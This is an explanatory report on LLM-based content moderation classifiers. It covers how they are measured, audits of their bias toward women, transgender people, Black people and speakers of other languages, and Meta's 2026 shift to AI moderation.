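# Making LLM content moderation classifiers less biased, more transparent and more representative of different values

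## What moderation classifiers do and the three faults to be fixed

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages and images an online service allows, and acting against the rest. Large platforms receive far more material than people could review, so they leave most first judgements to software. A moderation classifier is a model that decides whether a text or image breaks a rule. Platforms and AI developers increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as classifiers. Critics say that these classifiers treat some social groups worse than others, that outsiders can see little of how they work, and that they hold everyone to one set of values.

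### Where the classifiers sit

On a social platform, a classifier judges a post when someone publishes it or when another user reports it. Depending on the verdict, the platform may remove the post, show it to fewer people, suspend the account or escalate the case to a human reviewer.

A large model is often too slow and too expensive to check every post. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered system in which small, fast models screen everything and an LLM handles ambiguous cases, such as sarcasm or harassment that depends on cultural context. LLMs also label the examples used to train smaller classifiers, draft explanations for human reviewers and check old decisions for bias. An LLM's biases can therefore affect users even when a different model makes the final decision.

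In a chatbot, the classifier checks the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, and the reply before the user sees it. This is separate from the chatbot's own training to refuse certain requests. Anderson's *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4*, an introduction for general readers, gives an example from BlenderBot 3, an early Meta chatbot. When Anderson asked it how to poison someone slowly, a "sensitive topic filter" caught the question and sent back a stock reply. Filtered replies and refusals look much alike to users, which makes it hard to know what to complain about.

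### Four kinds of classifier

Toxicity scorers are the oldest kind of moderation classifier still in wide use. The best known, Perspective API, is a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader is to find it toxic. Site operators cannot give it their own rules. Much of the early research on biased moderation tested this service. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving elsewhere.

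A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to mark prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, usually under a fixed list of harms. When Anderson tried OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, a service for developers, its fixed list had seven categories covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. That list suits developers who are concerned about the same harms, but a patients' forum worried about bad medical advice would have found no category for it.

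Policy-following classifiers take the operator's written rules as input each time they judge content, so the operator can change the rules without retraining the model. Kath and colleagues consider this the main difference from older classifiers, which learn from thousands of hand-labelled examples and tend to miss hostility that avoids obviously toxic words.

The cheapest option is to paste the rules and the post into a request to a general model such as Gemini and ask for a verdict. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, users facing the loss of Perspective settled on roughly this approach. Unlike a policy-following classifier, a general model has not been tuned for moderation, and its existing biases affect its verdicts. Kath and colleagues summarise a 2025 comparison by Zhang in which two models trained to follow instructions, Flan-T5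 and OPT-IML, labelled too little as abusive. LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, whose developers had also tuned them on human ratings of their replies, labelled too much. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompt wordings. These models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of which way a current model is biased. It does suggest that rewording the prompt may not remove the bias, and that an operator should measure it first.

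### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers score a text before they label it. A toxicity scorer returns the score directly. With a guard model, an engineer can use the probability the model gives to the answer "unsafe". The operator picks a threshold, and any text that scores above it counts as a violation.

Anderson also sent the poisoning question to OpenAI's endpoint, which returned a violence score of 0.58 but didn't flag the question, so OpenAI's threshold must have been higher than that. A developer who had set a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked the question. Anderson reads the score as a 58% chance that the text contains violence. That is right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 58 of every 100 texts with this score contain violence.

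Four measures describe how well a classifier judges posts. To see how they differ, suppose 10,000 posts arrive and 300 of them break the rules.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Permitted | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier catches: 240 / 300 = 80%.
- The false-negative rate is the share of them that it misses: 60 / 300 = 20%.
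- The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags: 485 / 9,700 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rules: 240 / 725 = 33%.

The last two figures describe the same 485 mistakes. A company could truthfully say that its classifier leaves 95% of permitted posts alone, even though two out of three posts it flags are permitted. Permitted posts outnumber the others by 32 to 1, so flagging just 5% of them produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

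Precision therefore depends heavily on where the classifier is used. In a queue of user reports, half of which are justified, the same classifier flags 4,000 of 10,000 posts correctly and 250 wrongly, so its precision is 94%. In a stream where one post in a thousand breaks the rules, it flags 8 of 10,000 posts correctly and about 500 wrongly, so its precision is below 2%. Overall accuracy is even less informative. In the table, the classifier judges 94.6% of posts correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would judge 97% correctly.

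Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A lower setting might catch 270 of the 300 bad posts and wrongly flag 970 permitted ones, which raises recall to 90% but lowers precision to 22%. Improving both at once requires a better classifier. The right threshold depends partly on which mistake is worse, and a team looking for child abuse material will reasonably judge that differently from the host of a political forum.

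### Bias, opacity and limited value pluralism

Anderson sets out all three complaints. The first is bias, meaning here that a classifier's error rates differ between groups, either of people writing or of people written about. Anderson describes over-flagging, in which classifiers rate harmless speech about marginalised groups as hateful or toxic and so suppress discussion by and about them. An overall false-positive rate can hide this. Suppose that members of a minority wrote 970 of the 9,700 permitted posts in the table, and that the classifier wrongly flagged 194 of those. Their false-positive rate is 20% and everyone else's is 3.3%, but the overall rate is still 5%.

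Opacity means that outsiders lack the information they need to check the system, such as its training data, the rules as applied, the threshold, the error rates or the reason for a particular verdict. Anderson complained that OpenAI had admitted its moderation models were biased without publishing the measurements.

The fault of limited value pluralism is that classifiers enforce one standard on people who reasonably hold different ones. Anderson argues that classifiers encode their developers' opinions about acceptable speech, and that if a few companies supply them, those companies' values will dominate online discussion.

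A classifier can have any one of these faults without the others. One platform might wrongly flag 5% of permitted posts from every group but publish nothing about how its classifier works, so nobody outside can confirm that the error rates are equal. Another might publish its rules, its training data and the model itself, but ban all swearing, even on a forum where old friends insult each other for fun. A third might let each community write its own rules but use a classifier that misreads one dialect and wrongly flags its speakers under every set of rules.

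Fixing one fault can still depend on another, because measuring an error rate requires a rule about which posts are permitted. For example, members of an insulted group may reclaim a slur by using it among themselves without hostility. If the rule allows such uses and the classifier flags them anyway, those flags are false positives, and if they affect one group more than others, the classifier is biased. If the rule forbids every use of the word, the same flags count as correct and don't raise the error rate. The people flagged have the same grievance in both cases, but in the second their objection is to the rule, and making the classifier more accurate won't resolve it.

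Anderson names two early remedies, both from Stanford researchers. In a user-led audit, ordinary people probe a classifier with a tool called IndieLabel. The audit can expose a fault, but it leaves the repair to the company. Jury learning separately predicts the verdict of each annotator, a person who labels the examples used to train or test a classifier. It can change whose values the classifier applies, but the developer still picks the jury, the group of annotators whose predicted verdicts count.

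### Meta's change of 2026 and the dispute over it

These questions became more pressing in March 2026, when Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) says the new systems are built on LLMs. Meta promised to switch to them only where they consistently beat its existing methods. In one early test, they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. The 98% figure measures only coverage, so the systems could still perform badly in some of those languages.

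According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, Meta has already replaced half of all human review requests with LLMs and wants them to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. A model trained on many reviewers' decisions may well make fewer slips than any one reviewer, but it is also likely to learn the misreadings they share.

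In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the result was a "mess". According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), they said the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams have shrunk to half their former size, and users have more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations.

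Because these employees work inside the company, their testimony is good evidence that these failures happen and that repairs have become harder. But it includes no error rate, and staff who deal with complaints see only the cases that went wrong, so they cannot tell whether mistakes have become more common overall.

Meta's two percentages are relative, and the company gave no starting point for either. If human reviewers had produced the results in the table above, 13% fewer wrongful flags would mean 422 instead of 485, and 10% more violations found would mean 264 instead of 240. Precision would rise from 33% to 38%, which is a real improvement, but most of the people flagged would still be innocent. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company tests its systems by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If the 13% comes from tests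 of this kind, it measures agreement with Meta's experts on Meta's rules and does not address the complaint about values.

Meta also publishes a figure for precision, the share of posts it acted against that really broke the rules, which it estimates by having people re-examine a sample of those posts (*Precision*, 2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram for that quarter, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. The same document states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of removals and the second a share of all posts. With hundreds of billions of posts in the quarter, an error rate below 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes.

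Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. This is some evidence against a general collapse up to then. But the figures combine enforcement by LLMs, older software and people, and precision doesn't measure how many violations Meta missed.

It is also hard to tell whether the new systems caused a particular ban. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who lost an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, and a petition by more than 60,000 users for explanations and human review of appeals. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked it about, but users whose accounts were deleted cannot check this. It is also unclear who decides appeals. Constantin reports that Meta said in March it would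 give AI more power over them, but according to Meta's own statement from that month, people make the final decision on disabled accounts.

The employees and the company could both be right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes were on English posts, and that the new systems cut those by 20% but made 50% more mistakes on posts in other languages. Total mistakes would still fall by 13%. Meta says it tests for fairness, but its description of the testing includes no error rates by language or group.

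## Measuring whether a classifier treats groups differently

To measure error rates by group and language, an auditor chooses which groups and languages to compare, decides which kind of error matters, tests the classifier both on real text and on sentences that differ only in the group they name, and reports how much of each gap could be due to chance. Different choices can reverse the result. Two audits from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether classifiers flag too much or too little of what people write about women.

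### Choosing the groups and the error

A classifier could label every post about Black people correctly and still mislabel posts by Black people, so an auditor has to decide whether to compare groups as authors or as targets. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) compared them as authors. It added explicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity, or implicit ones such as dialect, to English texts and counted how often four LLMs changed their classification of the text as hateful or not. How often they did so depended on the ethnicity, the kind of marker and the size of the model. Most audits compare targets instead, because posts often name their target but seldom identify their author.

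Measuring differences in treatment requires choosing which groups to compare. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, drew up a list of 125 groups from anti-discrimination law, earlier research and platforms' own rules. They also added some that hate speech rules seldom protect, such as "anti-vaxxers". A classifier that lets through more insults to anti-vaxxers than insults to protected groups may be applying those rules as written.

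Which error rate to compare across groups depends on the harm being measured. The false-negative rate shows which groups a classifier leaves exposed to abuse, and the false-positive rate shows whose harmless speech it suppresses. A classifier can fail the same group in both ways, so an audit of hate speech detection needs both rates.

Some researchers use a third measure, demographic parity, which a classifier satisfies if it flags the same share of texts about every group. This is easy to check because it requires no labels, but it doesn't take into account what the texts contain. Suppose that 30% of comments mentioning gay people are abusive, and 10% of those mentioning straight people. A perfect classifier would fail the test by 20 percentage points because it would flag 30% and 10%, while a program that flagged half of all comments at random would pass.

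### Real text and identity-swapped sentences

Real posts labelled by people are the kind of material a classifier will moderate, but posts about different groups also differ in other ways. If people joke about Catholics more often than about Hindus, a classifier that handles jokes badly will make more mistakes on posts about Catholics, even if it ignores the word "Catholic".

An identity-swapped test removes that difference. The auditor takes one sentence, changes only the group it names, and checks whether the verdict changes.

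Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used both methods and set out the assumptions behind each. These assumptions differ, so neither method can replace the other. With real text, the auditor assumes that the human labels are right and that the texts about each group are equally hard to judge. With swapped sentences, the auditor assumes that a sentence means the same thing whichever group it names, which is often false. For example, telling women to stay in the kitchen insults them through a stereotype, but saying the same to Muslims means very little. Test sentences therefore tend to be short and blunt, unlike much real abuse.

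### Excess error

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, turn the identity-swapped test into one number for each group. They start from templates, which are sentences with a gap for the group's name. For each template, they record whether the classifier gets it wrong for the group in question (1 if wrong, 0 if right). They subtract the share of the other groups for which it gets the same template wrong, and then average over all templates:

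$$\text{excess error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i - \frac{y_i}{k-1}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of templates and $k$ is the number of groups. $x_i$ is 1 if the classifier misjudges template $i$ when it names the group being measured, and 0 otherwise. $y_i$ is the number of other groups for which the classifier misjudges the same template. The formula gives the excess false-negative rate when the templates are hateful and the excess false-positive rate when they are harmless.

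An invented example has four hateful templates and three groups, with 1 marking a sentence that the classifier missed.

| | Women | Muslims | Immigrants | Women minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Template 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Template 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Template 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

The last column adds up to 1. Dividing by the four templates gives 0.25, so the excess false-negative rate for women is 25 percentage points. The same calculation gives −12.5 points each for Muslims and immigrants.

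The three figures always add up to zero because the formula compares each group with the rest. A classifier that missed every hateful sentence would therefore have an excess error of zero for every group, so evaluations need to report the ordinary error rates as well as the excess ones.

Four templates are far too few to rule out luck. To estimate how much the gap depends on the choice of templates, Wang and Song drew 2,000 new sets of templates at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap for each. The 95% interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If it excludes zero, the choice of templates is unlikely to explain the gap. But seven groups, four models and two kinds of error make 56 intervals, and about three of them would exclude zero by luck even if there were no real gaps. A gap whose interval barely excludes zero is therefore weak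 evidence of a real difference.

### Missed hate against women

Wang and Song took their templates from HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short English test sentences that Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2021. HateCheck has 421 templates that appear in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. In September 2026 Wang and Song asked four LLMs to label each sentence and give a short reason.

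All four did very well by the usual standard, balanced accuracy, with scores above 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of two numbers: the share of hateful sentences judged correctly and the share of harmless sentences judged correctly.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
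| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 0.9% |

Hy4's gap of 8.3 points means that, over 325 templates, it missed about 27 more sentences about women than the average for the other groups. It also missed more sentences about immigrants, with a gap of 2.9 points. The most accurate of the four models has the second-largest gap for women, and the least accurate has the smallest, so comparing accuracy alone would not show a buyer which model treats groups most equally. Röttger and colleagues found the same unequal treatment in much older classifiers in 2021.

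The models' stated reasons suggest that they often read hostility toward women as dislike of an individual, but read the same hostility toward other groups as hate. Hy4 let "I really can't stand women like you" pass as "personal dislike toward a specific individual". When "trans people" replaced "women", it called the sentence hateful for expressing aversion to a group. This contrast appears in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but caught for other groups, and in 9 of the 16 for DeepSeek.

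The reason a model states may not be what produced its verdict. The count is also slightly too high, because Wang and Song found the contrasts by searching for set phrases. They took "toward a woman" as a sign that the model had classed the text as a personal quarrel, but their list has no matching phrase for a Muslim or an immigrant.

A more serious objection is that the swapped sentences may not be equivalent, which could account for some of the gap. "That woman" is the ordinary way to refer to one particular person, whereas a speaker who says "that Muslim" has chosen to bring up religion. DeepSeek treated a threat to murder "that woman" as aimed at an individual, but the same threat to "that trans person" as hate speech, and this may reflect a real difference in meaning. The objection doesn't excuse the whole gap, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can hardly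 be about one person.

To try to close the gap, Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt and ran all 2,947 sentences again. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Both remaining gaps were clearly above zero. The definition may have narrowed them, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a drop of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5.

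The definition raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It lists national origin but not immigration status, and the model's output gave this omission as the reason. An operator who pastes in a definition should check which groups it leaves out.

Most gaps in false positives, however, shrank towards zero on the templates shared by all seven groups. On all of HateCheck's harmless sentences, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The gaps shrank mainly because the shared templates leave out reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Sentences with these slurs made up 8 of GLM's 13 false positives on sentences about Black people.

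So GLM's main fault here is that it fails to recognise reclaimed slurs, rather than that it flags posts for mentioning Black people. This helps developers decide what to fix, but Black users lose the posts either way. The evidence is also weaker than for missed hate, because it comes from only 96 harmless templates.

MiniMax also wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hateful language in order to oppose it, at similar rates whichever group the quotation was about. Excess error can therefore be zero even if these mistakes mostly affect the people under attack, who may well do most of the quoting.

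All four models come from Chinese companies, and Wang and Song tested them only in English. HateCheck has been public for five years, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data. That would make the models look more accurate than they are on new text.

### Transgender people, women and Central Americans in web text

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, used real text and came to a different conclusion. They ran sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through three guard models and four filters of the kind developers use to remove unwanted text before training a language model. One of the filters is a blocklist of sexual vocabulary. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged, grouped by who the sentence mentioned.

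| | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |
| Sexual-vocabulary blocklist | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |

All three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, or more. These gaps are large and based on many sentences, but the table doesn't show how many of the flags were wrong.

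The gaps between groups may also partly reflect how Stranisci and colleagues chose the sentences. The group rates come only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The blocklist flagged many of these, so the sample contains many sexual words, especially in sentences that mention transgender people. If Llama Guard flagged 44% of the sentences with a blocklisted word and none of the others, regardless of which group they mentioned, it would flag 34% of the transgender mentions and 21.5% of the cisgender ones. That difference is three-quarters of the gap in the table. If MD-Judge flagged 60% of the sentences with a blocklisted word and 7% of those without one, it would reproduce its whole gap between transgender and cisgender mentions. Blocklisted words could explain at most about half of Llama Guard's gap between women and men.

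This calculation gives an upper limit. It shows that the guard models could produce most of the transgender gap by reacting to vocabulary, without reacting to transgender people as such. It doesn't show that the models are fair. Stranisci and colleagues point out that blocklists like this one also catch sex education and harmless mentions of identity. A model that flags the same words will suppress the same harmless text.

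Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, against 26.2% for the other regions together. Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many of their 9,975 sentences mention Central Americans, but there must be at least 400, because one filter flagged only 0.2% of them and a single sentence would be a larger share of a smaller set. The sexual blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, so nearly all of them contain a word on that list. Many may come from a few pornographic or advertising pages, and the intervals, which treat every sentence as independent, would then be too narrow. The 95.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how Llama Guard would treat a news report from Honduras.

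To find out how many flags were justified, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. By their judgment, the guard models' precision on these sentences was below 10%. Mistakes are likely to be more common in this sample than in ordinary use, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed.

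The students also applied a different standard. They weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of losing it, and some of the sentences they wanted to keep advertised escorts. On a service that bans such advertisements, those flags would be correct. The two students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences. Stranisci and colleagues call the exercise a first pass. The results support the view that guard models flag much text that a thoughtful reader would keep, but they can't show that the models do so more often for transgender people, because they aren't broken down by group.

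### Why the two audits seem to disagree

Wang and Song found models that overlook contempt for women, whereas Stranisci and colleagues found models that flag text mentioning women more than text mentioning men. The first reason for this difference is that they tested different systems on different tasks. Wang and Song asked general LLMs only whether a sentence was hateful. Stranisci and colleagues tested guard models, which check for a long list of harms, including sexual content, crime and breaches of privacy. An advertisement for a webcam site isn't hateful, but a guard model will probably flag it, and such advertisements mention women more often than men.

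The second reason is that real text varies in what people say about each group, and the templates were built to remove that variation. GLM's false-positive gap for Black people shrank by more than half once the wording was the same for everyone, and some of the gaps in web text would probably shrink too. Stranisci and colleagues did not run swapped sentences through the guard models, so we don't know how many gaps would remain.

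Both findings can be true of the same classifier. It might flag a harmless sentence about breastfeeding as sexual and classify an attack on women as a personal quarrel. Both errors harm women, but a single score for bias against women could come out near zero because over-flagging and under-flagging offset each other.

### Commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues tested five services that companies sell or give away to site operators: OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, Perspective API, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They sent about five million queries in 2024, using four labelled datasets and covering eight groups.

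The services made very different kinds of mistake. On a test set where most of the hate speech was indirect, without slurs or open abuse, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's service missed only 35.5% but wrongly flagged 39.1%. For some groups, it barely distinguished hateful sentences from harmless ones. It flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half were harmless.

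In the identity-swapped test, Hartmann and colleagues compared hate scores for the same sentence with the name of a marginalised group and with that of the matching majority, such as "gay" and "straight". The names of most marginalised groups scored higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. The names for Latino and Asian people scored about the same as the majority's or lower.

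This may come from the training data. In HateXplain, one of the test sets and a collection of posts that researchers also use to train classifiers, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral name for a marginalised group were hateful. A model trained on text like that can classify most of these sentences correctly by treating the name itself as a sign of hate. This would also explain why the services miss so much indirect hate, which often names no group.

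Hartmann and colleagues then read a sample of 928 false positives and sorted them by likely cause. Counter-speech made up between 6% and 9% of each service's false positives. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% for OpenAI, 6% for Amazon and 4% for Microsoft, and the other two services had none. For every service except Perspective, neutral sentences that only named a group were more common than either, at 15% to 27%. These are shares of the mistakes, so they don't show how likely a service is to flag a reclaimed slur. Measuring that would also require agreement on which uses count as reclaimed, and members of the same group disagree.

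OpenAI's endpoint was the least biased of the five in the swapped test. But in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) ranked it the least fair of four services, with the widest gaps on comments about sexual orientation, and ranked Google's the fairest. They used real comments and measured demographic parity, along with a variant that also accounts for how favourable a comment is to the group. Google's service scored nearly as well on these measures as a program that labelled comments at random.

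It also flagged a larger share of comments than its rivals, and a service that flags harmless and hateful comments alike will look fair by this measure. Error rates are more useful to an operator choosing between the two services. Achara and Chhabra also found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made some results fairer and others less fair, so an audit's results at one threshold may not hold at another.

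### Seven systems and one sentence

Differences between services also affect users who move from one site to another. Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with stock hateful, neutral and positive phrases. They tested seven systems on these sentences: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are evidence of the problem but don't measure current products.

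Mistral's endpoint gave a set of hateful sentences an average score of 0.943, while Perspective gave the same sentences 0.514. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.2, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems differed most on groups defined by education, class or interests, and least on sexual orientation, race and gender.

Two classifiers can score a sentence differently and still make the same decision, because part of the spread in scores is a difference of scale. In this test, OpenAI's endpoint flagged a sentence as hateful when its score passed about 0.40, and Mistral's did so when it passed 0.629, so a score of 0.5 was a violation only on OpenAI's endpoint.

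Positive sentences give clearer evidence that the classifiers differ in more than the scale of their scores. Fasching and Lelkes wrote statements in the form "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was a racial slur for Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those from OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude treated the slur as hateful regardless of context, while OpenAI's endpoint scored the sentences by their friendly tone. Either result could be right under some rule, but a user who writes such a sentence can't tell which rule applies. In *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication at the researchers' university, Fasching says that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use.

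Disagreement between systems does not show which of them is biased. Fasching and Lelkes had no human verdicts to compare the systems with, and are now collecting them. Their results do show that a finding about one classifier does not necessarily apply to another. Wang and Song's results support this, with gaps for women ranging from 0.6 to 8.3 points across four models.

### Gaps between languages

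All the audits so far used English. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on other languages. Its samples in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish were drawn from all public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each sampled tweet under Twitter's own rule against hateful conduct.

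Because the samples represent ordinary traffic, they contain very little hate speech, about 0.29% of tweets on average. This makes the test much harder than HateCheck, because precision falls when violations are rare. Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective API, the most popular open classifiers for each language, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. None combined high precision with high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate speech, but only by also flagging many tweets that weren't hateful. False positives were usually crude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group. Tweets that quoted hateful language also caused mistakes.

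The classifiers performed worst in the non-European languages. They also did worse in English than in several other European languages, despite all the research devoted to English. Human disagreement doesn't explain why they did worse in Arabic and Indonesian, because annotators agreed with each other about as well in those two languages as in English. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.43 in Arabic, 0.43 in Indonesian and 0.42 in English.

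Part of the difference in precision may arise because hateful tweets are rarer in some languages. In samples of the same size, native speakers found 84 hateful tweets in Indonesian and 314 in French. A classifier with the same error rates in both languages would therefore have lower precision in Indonesian. A fair comparison between languages needs false-positive and false-negative rates as well as precision. Having only 84 hateful tweets also makes estimates of recall imprecise. A classifier that caught 60 of them would have a recall of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 80%.

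The gap affects how many moderators a company needs. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and people review the top of the list. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most of the exposure to hateful tweets in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because there are more tweets in Arabic and partly because the classifiers rank them less accurately. A company that tests its classifier only in English would miss this difference.

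### What a minimal audit must contain

An operator with a modest budget can still run a useful audit. It needs at least these parts:

- **The rule and the groups.** The auditor writes down the rule that decides which posts are permitted, and lists the groups to compare, both as writers and as targets, in every language the service moderates.
- **A random sample of real posts in each language, labelled by native speakers.** It should yield a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each group, with intervals. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of 200 permitted posts from a group, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. With 2,000 posts the range is 4% to 6%. Hateful posts are harder to collect, since 10,000 random tweets would contain about 29. The auditor can add posts that a classifier scored highly, but must then weight the results to make up for it, or the sample will have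 the same flaw as the web sentences that a filter had already flagged.
- **Identity-swapped sentences, hateful and harmless.** Native speakers should write them afresh in each language and discard any whose meaning changes with the group. The results should give the excess error for each group next to the ordinary error rates.
- **Separate tests for reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and dialect.** These don't fit into templates that apply equally to every group, and they account for many of the wrongful flags that fall on particular groups.
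- **The exact set-up.** This means the model version, the prompt, any definition in it, the threshold and the date. Changing any of these can change which group comes off worst, as Hy4's treatment of immigrants did with one added definition, so the operator should repeat the audit after every such change.

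## Reducing group bias through data, training and thresholds

An audit can show that a classifier makes more mistakes about one group than another, but not why. A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can leave the gap open or widen it. Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to try, but adding a definition did not reliably close the gaps that Wang and Song found. The remedies below change the training data, the training method or the threshold, so the operator needs access to the model, or at least to its scores.

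### Finding the cause

The most familiar cause of group bias is the correlation between a group's name and abuse in the training data, as seen in HateXplain. Ratnakar Pawar, an engineer at Sony PlayStation, described this problem at a Stanford conference covered in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). He said the company's classifiers scored positive mentions of protected groups as probably discriminatory. The classifiers had learned from previously moderated content, in which those groups often came up in discriminatory remarks.

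Another cause of bias is training data that lacks a dialect. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested whether safety filters for image generators react to dialect itself or to any unfamiliar text. The researchers added random typos to prompts in Standard American English until a text-comparison model rated them about as different from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos barely changed how often one filter, NSFW-T, flagged harmless prompts, but rewriting the same prompts in Chicano English raised its false-positive rate by 28 percentage points.

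A third possible cause, which is harder to see, is a comment's topic rather than its words. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o comments that people had labelled harmless. About half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained no offensive term, so teaching it to tolerate swearing would not have prevented those errors. Still, comments without offensive terms outnumbered those with them by more than five to one, so a harmless comment that contained one was about five times as likely to be flagged.

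Wang and colleagues then took short comments that a model had wrongly flagged, and others it had correctly passed, and asked the same model who had probably written each one and in what situation. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories featured more strongly in the scenarios for the wrongly flagged comments, while race made little difference.

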